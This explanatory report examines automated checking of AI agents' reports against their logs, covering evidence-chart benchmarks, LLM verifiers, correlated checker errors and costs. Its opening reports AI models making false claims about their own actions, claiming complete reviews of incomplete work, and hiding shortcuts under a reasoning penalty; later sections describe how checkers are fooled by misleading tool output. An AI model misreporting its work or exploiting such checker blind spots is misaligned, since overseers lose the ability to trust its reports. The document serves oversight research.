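A support check on final reports can reward real improvements, because a model can pass by weakening a claim, naming the newspaper's source or discussing the toll record. The developer wants these improvements even if the model makes them only to pass. Google's penalty, by contrast, gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

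A checker that sees only the report can't detect what the agent left out or whether it searched as thoroughly as it claims. The agent can then pass more easily by omitting the toll record than by explaining why the neighbour is more believable. Training on such a check could therefore reduce visible leaps in reasoning while rewarding omissions and false accounts of the agent's work. Google's run doesn't show that this would happen, because its penalty applied to reasoning and not to reports. The closest evidence on support checks comes from Feng and colleagues' logic checker. Models that revised their reasoning to satisfy it passed more often, but their accuracy hardly improved. Those models were revising their answers and not being trained, but the incentive is similar.

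Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may already reward reports that look complete, although they didn't test this. OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then added impossible tasks to training and rewarded admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in nearly half of their incomplete runs. They might have done worse without the change, but it didn't solve the problem.

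Some training may make reasoning more faithful. *CRoS* reports a training reward that improves both accuracy and faithfulness, and tests faithfulness with planted hints. A developer who trains on a support check could similarly test the result differently, by comparing the agent's reports with its log and with evidence it could have left out.

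## Can the checks be automated, and how far do they scale?

A developer who wants to compare an agent's reports with its logs may have thousands of reports to check. Roberts and Aitken estimate that a full chart takes days or weeks, so nobody could chart them all by hand, and software has to do at least some of the work. The software has to turn prose into a chart before it can check anything, and published results for this step are poor.

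### Turning prose into a chart

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, tested language models on a simplified version of Wigmore's scheme. They collected 453 case descriptions from a Chinese court website. A language model drafted a chart of each case, and law students corrected the drafts. The finished charts contain 14,578 items of evidence, along with the facts they are meant to prove, the links between them and the generalisations behind the links. Each tested system is given only the case description and has to produce the chart.

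The chart includes the generalisations because a bad one can decide a case. For example, Edith Thompson was accused at her English trial of inciting Frederick Bywaters to murder her husband. The chart links her letters to Bywaters with the incitement through the rule that "older women tend to dominate".

The test scores links by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's links that are in the correct chart, and recall is the share of the correct chart's links that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

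F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by linking everything to everything. The best system in the main test, an agent built on GPT-4o mini, had a precision of 10.4%, a recall of 40.7% and an F1 score of 16.5%. For every 100 links in the correct charts, it drew about 392, of which 41 were right.

Shen and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to link evidence to facts whether or not the evidence supported them. This is the worst kind of mistake for a support check, because a false link makes an unsupported conclusion look supported.

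These were models from 2024 and early 2025. On a tenth of the data, an agent built on the larger GPT-4o reached 20.1%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 18.8% after seeing three worked examples. The scoring is also strict, because a system gets no credit for a defensible link the students left out.

Newer results are better, but on easier tasks. The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reached an F1 score of 51.5% for links in abstracts of clinical trials, nearly 12 points above the previous best. An abstract is much shorter than a case file, and the researchers had already marked the statements to be linked.

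Models seem to find facts more easily than they link them. *ARGUS* (2026) turns American employment-discrimination complaints into graphs of events. In a sample of 100 sentences, GPT-5 found 92% of those that stated facts but also picked out many that didn't. For *Capturing Legal Reasoning Paths from Facts to Law in Court Judgments* (2025), two legal experts checked a GPT model's charts of 57 sections of judgments. The model identified facts almost perfectly, but it drew more false links between legal rules and their application.

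### Having a second model check the chart

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and planted one structural fault at a time, such as a duplicate label, a link to a statement that doesn't exist, or a circle of statements that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times. For every kind of fault, it caught at least 96% of cases in at least one of the three checks.

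But the model also reported faults in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It did worse on graphs with exceptions, where it sometimes mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An ordinary program finds all of these structural faults by design, raises no false alarms and takes about a millisecond per graph, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model.

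Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks first, then calculating which arguments stand, and using a language model only for what remains. People would decide the cases that the model can't settle. This is sensible, but the study tested only structural faults, in graphs of three to ten statements. A graph with no structural faults can still contain an unsupported inference, such as one from "the owner's van was there" to "the owner burned the warehouse down".

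An exact check also covers only what somebody has specified. When Gemini drew its own graphs, it had to name the argument scheme behind each inference, but the software had no list of permitted names. In 24 of the 112 graphs, Gemini used names that aren't argument schemes, and neither the program nor the model reviewer had a basis for rejecting them.

### What three systems leave to people

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person and a language model build a chart together from a set of documents. In a demonstration, a researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. The argument therefore depends on the generalisation that what works in mice works in people. None of the papers states this generalisation,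 so GroundWork adds it to the chart and marks it as inferred.

The model can only propose changes. People decide whether to accept each one and how much each source should count. Four professionals who saw the system in guided sessions weighed sources differently. A lawyer gave priority to recent rulings from higher courts, while an immunologist discounted papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. Vink and colleagues didn't measure whether the charts were accurate, and they leave helping analysts notice missing evidence to future work.

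*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. A language model translates a sentence such as "people usually drive their own vans" into a formal rule. The user sees the rule in both forms and has to confirm it, which matters because the model may translate the same sentence differently on two runs. An ordinary program then works out the grounded extension. The largest built-in example, a court case about who owned a baseball, has 38 rules and 77 arguments, and the program recalculates the result in milliseconds. But the rules follow an existing analysis by Prakken, so the slow work was done before the software ran.

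The third system, *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026), is the only one of the three with a record of large-scale use. The police forensic institute in Brazil's Federal District has used it for four years of annual reporting on traffic accidents, with about 2,000 forensic reports in a year. CHARLIE uses a separate question for each detail it needs from each report, so finding six details, such as the location and type of collision, in 2,000 reports would take 12,000 questions.

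CHARLIE puts the answers in a table with links to the original reports, but it doesn't yet chart or weigh evidence. Analysts review everything it produces and draw all the conclusions themselves. Carneiro and colleagues show that a police institute can extract facts on this scale, but they give no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how often the facts are right.

### How fast the work grows

The number of questions CHARLIE asks doubles when the number of reports doubles. A search for double counting grows faster, because any two items might share a source. With *n* items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test:

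- 20 items make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs.
- 400 items make 400 × 399/2 = 79,800 pairs.

The larger case is about the size of Schum and Kadane's study of Sacco and Vanzetti. At 2.8 seconds per pair, a model would need nine minutes for the smaller case and 62 hours for the larger one, or much less if it tested many pairs at once. False alarms are therefore a bigger obstacle than computing time. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of the pairs in the larger case, somebody would have about 800 false alarms to read.

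Grouping the items by source first saves most of this work. If the 400 items come from 40 sources, there are only 780 pairs of sources to compare. This method would catch a newspaper that copied the neighbour, but not two neighbours who relied on the same street lamp. Even a perfect test of every pair can miss a dependence that appears only when three items are considered together.

Probability tables can grow faster still. In a Bayesian network, the table for a yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. The accelerant residue variable in the warehouse network has two parents, so its table has four rows. With ten parents it would have 1,024, and with twenty it would have more than a million, too many for anyone to fill in sensibly.

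Analysts can usually avoid such tables by drawing the arrows from the hypothesis to the evidence. Twenty items of evidence that are conditionally independent given the hypothesis then need 41 numbers, two for each item plus the prior. But the saving depends on that independence, which a check for double counting is supposed to test.

Once the tables are full, software still has to calculate the answer, and doing this exactly is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general. No known method is efficient on every network, and finding one would prove that P = NP. But if the arrows form a tree, exact calculation is quick even with thousands of variables. It becomes slow when many variables are densely connected, and software can then approximate the answer instead.

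The calculation is unlikely to be the bottleneck for a network with a few dozen variables, like those Hampson and van Leeuwen drew. Somebody first has to choose the variables and decide how they depend on one another, which Carneiro and colleagues describe as manual work.

### Small error rates add up

Suppose a chart has 50 links, and the software that drew it gets each link right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chart is free of wrong links is that probability multiplied by itself 50 times:

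| Accuracy per link | Average number of wrong links | Chance of no wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.999⁵⁰ = 95.1% |

A full chart of a decided case may have 250 links or more. If each link were 99% likely to be correct, independently of the others, only about 8% of 250-link charts would have no errors. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, so more charts would be entirely correct, but the faulty ones would contain more errors.

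A second check helps a lot if it catches most of the errors. If each link in a 50-link chart has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chart has a 7.7% chance of being faultless. A checker that corrects 80% of the wrong links reduces the error rate from 5% to 1% and raises the chance of a faultless chart to 60.5%. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the author and corrects only 20% of the wrong links, the chance rises to just 13%.

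### When the checker repeats the author's mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them, and every model was more likely to accept its own. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own.

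Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its original answer didn't help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies something visible in the image that would distinguish the two. A fresh run of the same model then looks only for that feature, without seeing either answer, and what it finds determines whether the original answer stands. This lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best re-solving method. In the warehouse case, the checker would find out where the van was at 22:50 instead of whether the owner started the fire.

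A checker designed differently from the model it checks can share that model's errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer but no reasoning. The models judged work such as essays and chatbot replies against fixed criteria. On 84 of the mistakes about which Jev was most confident, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so almost as often.

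Here "wrong" means different from the human raters' score, and the raters often disagreed with each other about these items. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of vague criteria.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked deep research tasks, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. That is encouraging for combining checkers from different companies, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both of them made, two independent checkers would overlap by about 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, and by 14% if each was wrong 25% of the time. The study also counted all errors, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch's 96% is for the most confident ones.

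Using a different model doesn't help if both models read the same faulty information. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One of its search tools could return at most 20 documents. The archive had 4,772 for the year 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent reading this could honestly report 20 documents, and a checker comparing the report with the output would find that they matched.

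Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on misleading output of this kind and gave them to three models to check. All three models accepted every answer. When Jeffries changed only the wording of the output, so that it stated the tool's limits, all three rejected every answer. The cases came from known defects, so these results don't show how common such defects are.

The checkers' verdicts also depend on the question they are asked. In a further test on 46 false answers that agents had actually written, the checkers received the missing facts separately. They still accepted 61% when asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, and none when asked whether the answer was correct. A support check that takes the agent's evidence as given can therefore approve a false report even when the checker has the facts to refute it.

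A search for toll records could fail in the same way. If the tool returned only the first 20 records and the van's was the 21st, the agent would report that it had found no record of the van, and the report would match its log.

### Cheaper designs

Checking everything is expensive if people do it and unreliable if models do. The studies that measured costs did so on different tasks, so the figures below give only a rough sense of scale:

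| Method | Measured cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Law students correct a model's draft chart (Shen and colleagues) | About 75 minutes and $9.40 per case, including a second person's check | Errors in the draft that look plausible |
| A program checks a small chart's structure (Bąba and Chudziak) | About 1 millisecond | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| A language model checks the same chart (Bąba and Chudziak) | 2.8 seconds | A few faults, and it rejects about one correct chart in ten |
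| A decision model makes about 5,000 judgements (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 6 cents in total, compared with about $20 for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Errors about which it is confident |

At 75 minutes each, a thousand reports would take 1,250 hours, and the students' charts were simpler than full Wigmore charts.

Checking only the links that the conclusion depends on can save time. If 8 of the 50 links matter and the software is 95% accurate on each link, the chance that it gets all eight right is 66%, compared with 7.7% for the whole chart. At 99% accuracy, the chance for the eight links is 92%.

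GroundWork lets an analyst look for these links by setting evidence aside and seeing what changes. In one demonstration, the question is whether the US Air Force's failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. Setting aside one inspector general's report removes half of the supporting evidence, so an analyst should check that report first. But this method finds only links that are on the chart. It is safer to start from the conclusion and work out what would have to be true for it to hold, which is how the analyst of the warehouse report noticed that nothing established when the fire began.

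Random sampling is much better for judging a system than for confirming that a single report has no errors. If 2 of a report's 50 links are wrong, checking 10 at random has only a 36% chance of finding at least one of them. But if somebody checks 300 random links from many reports and finds no errors, the system's error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time. The developer can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

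The remaining option is to check every step with a cheap judge and pass only the doubtful steps to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if Jev judged every item and a language model rejudged those Jev was unsure of. On seven of nine sets of questions, this matched the best language model for less than half the cost. The combination was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for passing items on.

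*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), an earlier paper by Bąba and Chudziak, supports using the extra effort selectively. They had several models debate how the statements in an argument were related. Debating only the low-confidence links gave the best results, while debating every link did no better than the strongest simpler method.

Sending only the doubtful steps to a person has the same weakness as sending them to another model, because nobody checks the mistakes the first model is confident about. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of the steps the model approved. They would catch some of these mistakes and could estimate roughly how many remain.

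All of these designs reduce the work of checking links that are already on the chart, but none would find the toll record. To find it, the checker needs its own access to the records, through a tool that lists what it searched and what it left out. For the warehouse report, one such search would test the conclusion better than checking every link.
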